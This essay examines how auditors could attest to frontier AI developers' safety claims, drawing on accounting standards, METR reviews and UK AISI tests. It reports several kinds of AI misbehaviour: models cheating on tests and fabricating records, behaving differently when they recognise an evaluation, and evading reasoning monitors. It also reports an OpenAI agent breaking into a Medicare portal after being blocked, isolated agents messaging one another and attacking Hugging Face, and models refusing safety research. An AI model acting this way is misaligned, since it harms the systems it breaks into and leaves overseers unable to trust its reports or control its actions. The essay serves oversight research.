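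The scores also varied with how much reasoning the testers allowed. They ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness and stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% with the other. ARC-AGI-3 isn't a test of dangerous abilities, but if it had a danger mark at 50%, as Tern's test does, Astra would have crossed it at three of the six reasoning settings with the standard harness and at all six with the other.

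OpenAI had noticed a similar effect before with the model Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two settings that also retained the model's reasoning and condensed its conversations.

The right test conditions depend on what the score is for. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms. An auditor of a safety case should usually insist on the setup that produces the model's best performance, because a determined user will look for that setup. But checking several setups is expensive. ARC Prize's twelve runs of Astra cost about $360,000 in total, which is within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimated for an entire audit at AAL-1.

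METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had trouble deciding what to count as a success when it tested Sol in June 2026 (METR 2026). METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person, in hours, if the model completes such tasks half the time. Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same harness, by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task didn't allow.

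| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can reliably measure |

METR considered none of these numbers robust. It also believes the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how much a model cheats, so another tester might have found different numbers.

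METR nevertheless concluded that Sol wouldn't make fully automated AI research possible, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. An accountant would call this an analytical procedure, because METR judged the model by whether its abilities fitted a pattern. That might be enough for limited assurance, but a general trend is hardly precise enough for reasonable assurance.

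Unclear instructions can also make a result ambiguous. In one cyber test, UK AISI named several systems as out of scope but didn't say how the agents were allowed to use the open internet. Sol took two unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI reports that AISI considers the missing instruction a possible contributing cause. An auditor who saw only the number of violations wouldn't know how much to blame the model.

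### Models that recognise a test

The PCAOB warns that watching staff at work has limited value as evidence, partly because staff may work differently when observed. Models can also behave differently if they recognise that someone is testing them. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that this recognition, known as evaluation awareness, had risen during an experimental training run.

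OpenAI has since found that each generation of its models is better at recognising tests, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Stronger models more easily notice synthetic data, inconsistent tool responses, and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular behaviour, so a new model may recognise a test that its predecessor did not.

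The evidence is mixed on whether models behave better when they notice a test. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real use of Codex. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. In their reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

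The models' success seems to have depended most on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match the test to real cases only approximately, and that six models are a small sample.

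By contrast, *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, found that all three open-weight models in the study behaved unsafely less often when they suspected a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 24% of episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it didn't. If that holds more generally, simulations will make such models look safer than they are. But the effect wasn't consistent. In one episode, a model suspected a test, considered refusing a hazardous task, and then did it anyway.

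*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, which it describes as very tentative, using a test in which models had an opportunity to cheat. After peralice added one line telling the model that the test was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

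These findings mean an auditor can't correct for evaluation awareness by marking every result down by a fixed amount. The auditor would need to know how it affects the particular model on the particular test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that developers don't yet supply this information. Anthropic reported substantial evaluation awareness in 43% of its behavioural audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, but according to cheema, it gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

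A single rate of evaluation awareness may not be very informative. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compares six ways of measuring it in open models and finds that the results are barely correlated, so a model could score low on one measure and high on another. Consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's findings, *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) recommends that testers report how models interpret a test instead of concentrating on how often they recognise one.

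Auditors could look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it knows it is being tested, but this evidence may be getting weaker. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that asked the models to evade monitoring. Its later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is even better at evading monitoring in some tests and shows more signs of evaluation awareness, according to passages from OpenAI's system card that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a model didn't recognise a test just because its reasoning never mentions one.

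Evaluation awareness also limits what clean trials can show. The 3/n bound applies only to the conditions of the test, so if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, more trials of the same kind won't show how it behaves elsewhere. METR makes a related point about Sol, whose misbehaviour was fairly overt. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported this misbehaviour, because that suggests OpenAI would catch worse tendencies too. If future models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection.

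### Whether the evidence can get good enough

Brundage and colleagues are optimistic that auditors can obtain much better evidence. Their higher assurance levels give auditors deeper access. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to monitor live systems continuously, and to make their tests reproducible and, where possible, automated, so that they can apply them consistently to different companies and repeat them as systems change. They recommend investing in research and early pilots to make the two highest levels feasible.

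Some of the tools that reasonable assurance would need already exist. UK AISI has released one that keeps running a test where the results are uncertain and stops where the estimates are precise or stable, which could make large tests cheaper. OpenAI uses auditing agents with a lot of computing power to search for failures. According to Infobae, these agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks and fabricating records. An auditor could use similar agents to look for problems that a fixed set of questions would miss.

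Sceptics doubt that test results can support conclusions about how a model behaves outside the test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make sure that results are informative beyond the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, thinks that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that results become less reliable as systems grow more complex. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that with situationally aware models, "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe nobody is watching.

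None of these sceptics was discussing audit opinions, and they think tests have some value. Mallen also told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. But an auditor who gave a positive opinion on how a model will behave would have to generalise from tests to real use, and the sceptics distrust that step.

Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to include early design decisions, which would provide evidence that doesn't depend on how the model behaves in a test. For example, a developer might have changed its training methods to limit what the model can do with biological or chemical weapons. The auditor would still need a way to know whether the change had worked.

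The optimists' proposals would most help auditors verify claims about the tests themselves. With full access and reproducible tests, an auditor could be confident that the developer ran a test as reported and left nothing out, but this wouldn't establish that the test resembles real use. Access to a model's internals might help if auditors could use it to detect when the model recognises a test, but they would still have to work out how the model would have behaved if it hadn't. Monitoring captures behaviour in real use, but mostly after the release that the audit opinion was supposed to inform.

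Better evidence would come from comparing test results with later behaviour across many models, as Hsu and Arnesen began to do. If the gap proved small and stable, auditors could allow for it. Hsu and Arnesen covered six models and found gaps from 10 to 37 points, so auditors can't do that yet. For now, the sceptics seem to be right about audit opinions on behaviour in real use.

### The assurance attainable now

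The table applies this to the five claims about Tern, on the assumption that the auditor can inspect the developer's original records and test the version planned for release. No standard sets these levels for AI, so they are judgements about the evidence available in late 2026.

| Claim | Assurance attainable now | Evidence | What would have to improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safety committee approved Tern before release. | Reasonable | Original minutes, dated signatures, membership records, interviews | Little, apart from records that staff can't alter unnoticed |
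| Staff ran the 200-question test and reported it as they ran it. | Reasonable on whether the report matches the logs; usually limited on whether it leaves out other runs | Test plan, original logs, rescored answers, records of computing jobs | A complete register of test runs that the testing team can't edit |
| With its safeguards off, Tern scores below 50% under the stated conditions. | Reasonable for the score under those conditions; neither level for what Tern could do under any others | A full rerun on the release version, with the harness and number of attempts fixed in advance | Agreed ways of getting the most out of a model; reliable checks for deliberate underperformance |
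| Tern's safeguards withstand 400 hours of attack by ten specialists. | Reasonable for an attack that has already taken place; at most limited for a similar one in future | Complete attack logs, confirmation from the attackers, checks on their skill and access | Repeated attacks by independent teams; comparison with attacks in real use |
| The overall risk of releasing Tern is acceptable. | Neither | Test results, expert estimates and incident records can inform a decision but can't support an opinion | A limit set by a public authority; an accepted method of estimating the risk; a record of predictions that people can check |

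## The date of the opinion and how long it holds

An opinion on a safety case covers a particular date or period. If an auditor concludes that Tern's safeguards blocked at least 99% of dangerous requests on 1 March, the conclusion doesn't cover 2 March. A day makes little difference to most company accounts, but a developer can change a model's safeguards in an afternoon.

### One date or several months

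Software companies often reassure their customers with a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines the company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on the design of the controls on one date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually between three months and a year.

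Suppose Tern's engineers occasionally switch off its filter for a day to save computing power. A Type 1 auditor who visited on any other day would find a well-designed filter running. A Type 2 auditor would check a sample of days and might catch the problem. If the filter was off on 9 days out of 180 and the auditor checked 25 days at random, the auditor would have about a 25% chance of missing all nine. The IAASB accepts that it is generally harder to get assurance about a period than about a point in time.

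A Type 2 report also goes out of date. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor's conclusion on a process ordinarily covers only the period examined, and the auditor gives no conclusion on whether the process will keep working. The IAASB suggests that a report on a company's controls might warn readers of this, because conditions change and staff may become less careful.

The two forms suit different claims about Tern:

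| Claim | Form that suits it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The safety committee approved Tern. | One date | The approval happened once. |
| With its safeguards off, Tern scores below 50% under the stated conditions. | One date | The weights of a fixed version don't change. |
| Tern's safeguards block at least 99% of dangerous requests. | One date for the test result; a period for use by customers | The developer could switch a filter off, or apply it to only some customers. |
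| Staff review flagged accounts within 24 hours. | A period | Staff may keep up in a quiet week and fall behind in a busy one. |
| The weights stay private. | A period | A thief needs only one lapse. |

A new safeguard has no operating history at release, so an auditor can't give a period opinion on it. The auditor could test how the same staff and software performed on the developer's previous model. Otherwise, a regulator would have to decide on the release with only an opinion on the safeguard's design, and wait several months for an opinion on its operation.

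### Facts that surface after the auditor signs

An auditor may test Tern on 1 March and sign the report on 20 March. Under ISAE 3000, the report's date can't be earlier than the day the auditor has the evidence for the conclusion. The developer must date its written representations as close as practicable to the report's date, but not after it, so that they cover nearly everything the developer knew when the auditor signed.

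Paragraph 61 of the standard covers what accountants call subsequent events. The auditor's duty depends on when a fact arose and when the auditor learned of it.

| Fact about Tern | Auditor's duty |
|---|---|
| On 10 March, between the test and the signature, the developer loosens a filter. | Consider how this affects the safety case and the report before signing. |
| On 5 April, the auditor learns that staff had hidden a higher test score in February. | Respond appropriately, because knowing this on 20 March might have changed the report. |
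| On 5 April, the developer connects Tern to a new tool. | None under paragraph 61, because the fact did not exist on 20 March. |

The auditor has no duty to look for new facts after signing. If the auditor learns of a fact that might have changed the report, the IAASB says only that the auditor may need to discuss it with the company or take other suitable action, and leaves the auditor to judge whether to withdraw the report.

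It can be hard to tell when a fact about a model became true. Suppose somebody discovers in April a phrasing that gets past Tern's safeguards. If the developer has changed nothing since the auditor signed in March, the phrasing would have worked then too, so the weakness already existed. The effect on the opinion depends on what the auditor attested. The claim that Tern blocked 99.2% of 2,000 particular requests would still be true, but the claim that Tern gives a novice no meaningful help may have been false all along.

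### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and OpenAI didn't find out for nearly eight weeks.

In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines. After another agency's website blocked its access to some data, the agent turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It got in on 18 June and opened non-public files. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* describes the model as unreleased. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

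After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, OpenAI reviewed billions of earlier runs. It discovered the Medicare breach on 11 August, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. On 10 September, it emailed the agency that runs the breached portal, using an address meant for public tip-offs. OpenAI attributed the month's delay to "validating and investigating the facts", as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports. The public learned of the breach on 24 September, Australian time, when the prime minister announced it, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

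Suppose an auditor had signed a clean opinion on OpenAI on 1 July, 13 days after the breach. Whether the auditor should later have withdrawn the opinion would depend on the claim it covered.

The agent ran on an unreleased model with different safeguards, so an auditor's opinion that a public model met its test thresholds could still be correct, though that would be little consolation to the Australian government.

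An opinion that no agent had gained unauthorised access to an outside system in the first half of 2026 would have been wrong when the auditor signed it. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact of the Medicare breach "relatively minor", but even one breach is material to a claim that there were none. The auditor should withdraw such an opinion and tell its users why.

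The auditor should probably also withdraw an opinion that OpenAI's monitoring caught such access within days, since it took 54 days to catch this instance. The July attack on Hugging Face would not make either opinion wrong, because it happened after the period they covered, but it would be a good reason for the auditor to ask OpenAI whether anything similar had happened earlier.

Even a careful auditor could easily have missed the breach. OpenAI didn't know about it on 1 July, so it could honestly have signed a representation that it had provided all the relevant information it knew of. Rereading a random sample of runs would hardly have helped either, because a sample of 10,000 runs from a billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of including any particular run. The auditor would have needed a targeted search, for example for agents that kept trying after a website refused them.

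By 20 August, OpenAI knew of the breach but was still investigating it. If an opinion had been dated that day and OpenAI had waited to tell the auditor until it was sure of the facts, its representation to the auditor would have been false. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in October that the company would now notify affected parties even before it fully understood an incident, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. An auditor should ask to be notified equally early.

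Since ISAE 3000 doesn't require the auditor to keep checking, the contract should require the developer to report any fact that might have changed the opinion. Otherwise the auditor may be among the last to know. If OpenAI had told the auditor immediately, the wrong opinion would have stood for 41 days, compared with 85 if the auditor had relied on the news.

The auditor also shouldn't have rushed out a corrected opinion. The Straits Times reports that in October, OpenAI was still reviewing its agents' tests going back to November 2025, so it could have found more breaches from before July.

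### What changes after release

A developer can keep a model's name while changing much of what an auditor tested. Attackers and ordinary users change too.

| What changes | Example for Tern | What the change could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint, a saved copy of a model from one stage of training | The developer substitutes a copy with more training. | Every test result |
| System prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation | New instructions tell Tern to be more helpful to science students. | The blocking rate |
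| Filters | Engineers loosen one because it blocks too many harmless questions. | The blocking rate and the number of flagged accounts |
| Tools | Tern gains access to laboratory software. | What Tern can help a novice do |
| Routing, the choice of which model answers a request | At busy times, some requests go to a cheaper model. | Whether customers get the model the auditor tested |
| Users | The number of customers triples. | Whether staff can still review accounts within 24 hours |
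| Methods of attack | Someone publishes a phrasing that gets past the safeguards. | The blocking rate in real use |

The developer controls the first five and could log every change for the auditor. It doesn't control its users or their methods of attack, so Tern can become more dangerous even if the developer doesn't change it.

A newer checkpoint of the same model can be more capable, as UK AISI found when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, it reported that Mythos Preview had finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. In May, it reported that a newer checkpoint had finished in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

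Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two checkpoints were equally capable and finished nine attempts between them, luck alone would put the newer one at least this far ahead about 18% of the time. But Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the newer checkpoint also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. So it probably was more capable.

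Suppose Anthropic's framework had required stronger safeguards for any model that finished the network attack in at least half of its attempts. An auditor could have correctly reported in April that Mythos Preview was below that threshold. A reader in May who had only the model's name could not have known that this opinion was about a different checkpoint.

The mix-up can also occur before release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that Mythos Preview was the name of both an early internal checkpoint and a much stronger April version, which Anthropic gave to its Project Glasswing partners. Some people who argued that the model was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were relying on tests of the early checkpoint, and they were right about that checkpoint.

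An auditor can avoid this by identifying the checkpoint with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model's weights. Changing even one weight would almost certainly change the code. The developer would also have to prove that customers' requests go to the model with that code. The auditor would need to record the system prompt, filters and tools as well, because a hash of the weights doesn't cover them.

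### Conditions, expiry dates and monitoring

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and the conditions under which it remains valid, and to have the finding lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. For Tern, the auditor might write:

> This opinion concerns Tern as configured on 1 March. It lapses on 1 September, or sooner if the developer changes the weights, adds a tool or loosens a filter, if anyone outside the developer obtains the weights, or if the blocking rate in weekly tests falls below 99%.

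The expiry date guards against changes that nobody notices. Suppose there is a 3% chance each week of an unnoticed change that would invalidate the opinion. The chance that the opinion still holds is then 67% after 13 weeks, 45% after 26 and 20% after a year. To keep that chance above 80%, the opinion would have to expire within seven weeks. Nobody has measured the real rate for frontier models, but a yearly audit cycle, which some legislators favour, looks slow.

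Progress elsewhere in AI is another reason for short periods. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the length would grow almost sixfold in a year. Attackers could use newer models to look for weaknesses in Tern's safeguards, even though a fixed copy of Tern wouldn't itself improve this way.

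Brundage and colleagues propose auditing each part of a developer's work at a pace that matches how quickly it changes. Things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, would get periodic in-depth assessments. Major changes, such as a new release or a serious incident, would trigger a further review. Software would continuously monitor what changes fastest, including the model's behavior through its programming interface and whether its configuration still matches the one the auditor examined.

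A review after an incident depends on someone reporting it. In November 2026, the Australian government accepted the recommendations of its review into the Medicare breach. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that the government will make companies report immediately when a model acts out of control. But the recommendation only asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government has not yet set deadlines or penalties, or defined which behaviour companies must report. If Australia makes reporting compulsory, auditors would be more likely to learn about incidents that a developer would rather keep to itself.

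### The costs of keeping an opinion current

Repeated audits cost money, though a renewal should be cheaper than a first audit. ISAE 3000 lets an auditor reuse evidence from an earlier engagement after checking whether any changes affect its relevance. For Tern, the auditor could keep the capability result and retest only the safeguards, as long as the weights and tools had stayed the same and nobody had found better ways to bring out the model's abilities. Continuous monitoring also creates a security risk, because it gives outsiders permanent access to a developer's systems.

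False alarms may be a bigger nuisance. Suppose the monitoring software sends Tern 2,000 new dangerous requests each week, and the true blocking rate stays at 99.2%. In about 13% of weeks, more than 20 requests will get through by chance, putting the measured rate below 99%. Under the conditions above, the opinion would lapse about seven times a year if the auditor kept renewing it, even though Tern had not changed. Requiring two bad weeks in a row would reduce the false alarms to less than one a year, but a real failure would go unreported for at least another week.

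Automatic withdrawal could also discourage repairs. If every change to a filter ended the opinion, a developer that discovered a weakness might put off fixing it until the auditor was free. The specimen wording partly avoids this problem by mentioning only changes that loosen a filter. But engineers may not know whether a change has loosened a filter, since the same change could make it catch more requests about toxins and fewer about viruses.

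The more basic objection is that nobody can sensibly sign an opinion that changes every day. An auditor who signs takes responsibility for having enough evidence on the date of the opinion, and needs the developer's representations for the same date. Monitoring software can update the blocking rate daily, but it can't assess whether the biologists' judgement about Tern's 50% mark still makes sense. The auditor's independence may also suffer. If the developer comes to rely on the auditor's monitoring to find failures, the auditor is effectively running one of the controls it has to judge for the next opinion.

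A changing opinion is also hard to use. If an insurer writes a one-year policy on Monday and the opinion lapses on Thursday, it can't easily cancel the policy. In a later dispute, the insurer will need to prove which version of the opinion it relied on.

These objections are convincing against an opinion that renews itself, but less so against one that can lapse automatically. The auditor could sign an ordinary dated opinion and publish a separate notice of whether its conditions still hold. Software could suspend the opinion when a condition failed, and only the auditor could reinstate it, after reviewing new evidence. ISAE 3000 seems to allow this, because it lets an auditor report with a symbol as long as the full written report is readily available, for instance through a link. The notice would have to make clear that "no condition has failed" means only that the monitoring hasn't detected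 a failure, or readers might mistake the notice for a new opinion.

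## What outside assessors of frontier models have stated so far

Outside assessors have published conclusions about frontier models for several years, and some of these conclusions read much like audit opinions. METR lists assessments in partnership with developers going back to March 2023, when it assessed GPT-4 and Claude. Since 2025 it has also reviewed developers' written arguments about risk, which is closer to attestation.

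### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published in October 2025, covers the risk that the company's models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might commit sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged this risk to be very low but not fully negligible. They wrote the report as practice for obligations that Anthropic's safety framework might later impose. It is much like a safety case, with a claim about risk, an argument that covers nine routes to catastrophe, and supporting evidence. On one route, a model poisons the training data of its successors.

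METR spent about ten weeks on its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, an internal review, sample data from earlier tests, and answers to questions. METR rated the report's major claims on whether the information was adequate, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. It called an issue critical if it would probably change the report's key conclusion, significant if it only added meaningful uncertainty, and minor if it was very unlikely to matter.

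Under these ratings, an error is material only if it overturns the top claim, which can be too lenient a standard. METR partly avoids this problem by also publishing the lesser issues. It found no critical issues and agreed that "catastrophic sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is low". Elsewhere in the review, it calls the risk from internal use of Opus 4 "very low". An accountant would have used the same wording throughout, since a regulator might treat low and very low risk differently.

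METR also asked Anthropic to confirm ten assumptions in what it calls an assurance checklist. These included that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability, and that METR's access was good enough to bring out the model's best performance. An accountant would call the answers representations. METR asked Anthropic to let its own employees read the answers, and then arranged to interview some who had not yet seen them. It had completed only one interview when it published the review, and that employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers.

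Anthropic initially said that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR could not directly verify another important claim, Anthropic's estimate of how much more effective computing power it had used to train Opus 4 than an earlier model.

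METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. After about three weeks, METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". Its two major objections were that evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's tests of the model's goals, and that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees.

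METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. An auditor who has to sign before release wouldn't have this evidence, and might reach a more doubtful conclusion from the same documents.

METR was more critical of a section in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report where Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic relied mainly on the same survey, which asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest possible answer was a chance below 50%, so even a unanimous result could not distinguish a 1% chance from a 49% chance. Five employees initially gave a higher answer or a different kind of answer. After following up with them, Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model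 met the threshold, although one participant had never directly answered the question.

An auditor would call this a misstatement. METR rated it significant but not critical, and Anthropic was expected to correct it. Even allowing for the correction, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk is very low but finds Anthropic's evidence "inadequate to establish this". METR based its view on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

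METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk is very low but rejected the claim that Anthropic's report had shown it. An auditor of the report would care most about that rejection. An accountant attesting that the evidence supports the conclusion would have had to give a qualified or adverse opinion.

METR published two versions of each 2026 review, one of Anthropic's report as METR first received it and one that takes later revisions into account. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original version. Publishing both versions is an improvement on the 2025 review because it lets readers see what the developer's own checks had missed. The 2025 review gives only the number of issues in an earlier draft (6 significant and 17 minor) and the number that remained (3 significant and 9 minor).

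Outside review of these reports is not automatic. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not.

### Assessments of models and incidents

Assessors more often examine a model than a developer's argument about it. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used an earlier version of the assurance checklist. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). For a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR wrote that many of its checks "rely on specific assurances by OpenAI". The results therefore depend partly on OpenAI's assurances and partly on METR's tests, and a reader would have to decide how much weight to give each.

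In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an API. OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently without the usual safeguards), access to the model's raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire. METR could not produce a robust time horizon estimate because Sol cheated, but it concluded that the model did not meet the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. METR warned readers not to interpret the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

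The British government's institute has published a finding that is closer in form to limited assurance. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found "no confirmed instances of research sabotage", though two of the models often refused to engage with such research. This wording leaves open whether there were suspicious cases that weren't confirmed, which an auditor giving limited assurance couldn't leave unresolved. The study is also an evaluation rather than an attestation, because Souly and colleagues had no developer's statement to judge. When the institute's tests were new, techUK (2024) reported that they were not meant to label models "safe" or "unsafe".

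METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident rather than a model. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents it had meant to isolate from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research contractor spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked on seven questions agreed with OpenAI, including how the agents had collaborated and whether they had tried to conceal their actions.

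OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and provided about 285 transcripts it had selected. METR noted the limits of this material, and OpenAI invited the team back twice, eventually providing about 1,300 transcripts. To test whether these were complete, METR randomly sampled 100 of the agents' messages and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. An auditor would recognise this as a good test of completeness, because it compares two sets of records the agents had produced separately.

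The investigation had weaknesses that an audit report would also have to disclose. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR had AI agents analyse them. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that made up about 5% of the attackers, and METR couldn't rule out that Sol had misled it. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident. In this case, METR couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. METR also hadn't seen OpenAI's own report on the attack before publication, so it couldn't vouch for that report.

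### How close these come to limited assurance

The table compares METR's five assessments with the elements of an attestation. METR took no payment for any of them, though it accepts free access and computing from developers.

| | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 (2025) | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 (2026) | Automated research by Opus 4.6 (2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | Hugging Face attack (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
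| Whose statement | Anthropic's | Anthropic's | Anthropic's | None | None |
| Criteria | METR's ratings of evidence and reasoning | The same ratings | The same ratings | A threshold in OpenAI's framework | None; seven questions agreed with OpenAI |
| Time and access | Ten weeks; unredacted report and internal documents | Three weeks; unredacted report and internal documents | Seven weeks; non-public supplement to the report | Two versions of the model and its raw reasoning | Six days on site; about 1,300 transcripts |
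| Representations | Ten assumptions, checked with one employee | Answers to more than two dozen questions | Summaries of the survey and follow-ups | Questionnaire answers and test scores | That the transcripts were unredacted |
| Conclusion | Agrees that the risk is low | Agrees that the risk is very low but not negligible | Agrees that the risk is very low, but not that the report shows it | Does not believe the model meets the threshold | Answers to the questions, with no overall opinion |
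| Developer's power over the text | Review before publication | Veto | Veto | Approval | Redaction |

None of the five assessments amounts to limited assurance under ISAE 3000. The Sol test and the Hugging Face investigation could not be attestations because METR had no statement to attest to. OpenAI's framework supplied a threshold, so METR might have made the Sol test a direct engagement, but it would have needed better measurements.

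The three reviews of Anthropic's reports come closer to an audit attestation. Each has a responsible party, a written statement, an outside examiner and a published conclusion. But nobody had defined a very low risk or how to measure it. METR rates the quality of the evidence, not the level of risk, so another reviewer could use the same ratings and reach a different view of the risk. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR complained that Anthropic had not specified how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count against its claim that the model lacked dangerous goals. An auditor would have to turn down the work without suitable criteria.

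The wording also differs. METR says it agrees with the statement, which sounds stronger than a limited assurance conclusion, but it did less checking than reasonable assurance would require. The 2025 review would probably rank at AAL-1 in Brundage and colleagues' scheme, with a few features of AAL-2, such as access to the safety argument and an interview with staff.

METR came closest to a true attestation when it checked the redactions in Anthropic's 2025 report. Anthropic blacked out some passages in the public version, marked where they were, and cited protection against misuse and commercial sensitivity as its reasons. METR compared the public and unredacted versions and concluded that Anthropic had marked its redactions accurately and that they fitted the stated reasons. This claim has a responsible party, usable criteria and nearly complete evidence, and METR itself used the word "attest"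 for it. An accountant could perhaps have given reasonable assurance on it. But readers learn from it only that Anthropic hid nothing from the public version beyond the marked redactions.

### Payment, access and capacity

An assessor's conclusion is worth little if the assessor couldn't risk giving a negative one. METR takes no fee, which helps, but it still depends on developers for access. In the Hugging Face investigation alone, it used about $400,000 of free computing, which is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimate for the cost of an entire AAL-1 audit. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its free access and its work on unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies.

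METR worried that a harsh Hugging Face report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. It acknowledged that this worry influenced judgement calls about drafting, editing and redactions, but it stood by its substantive conclusions. An accountant with the same worry would probably have to treat it as a threat to independence, even though METR's motive was to get more information to the public.

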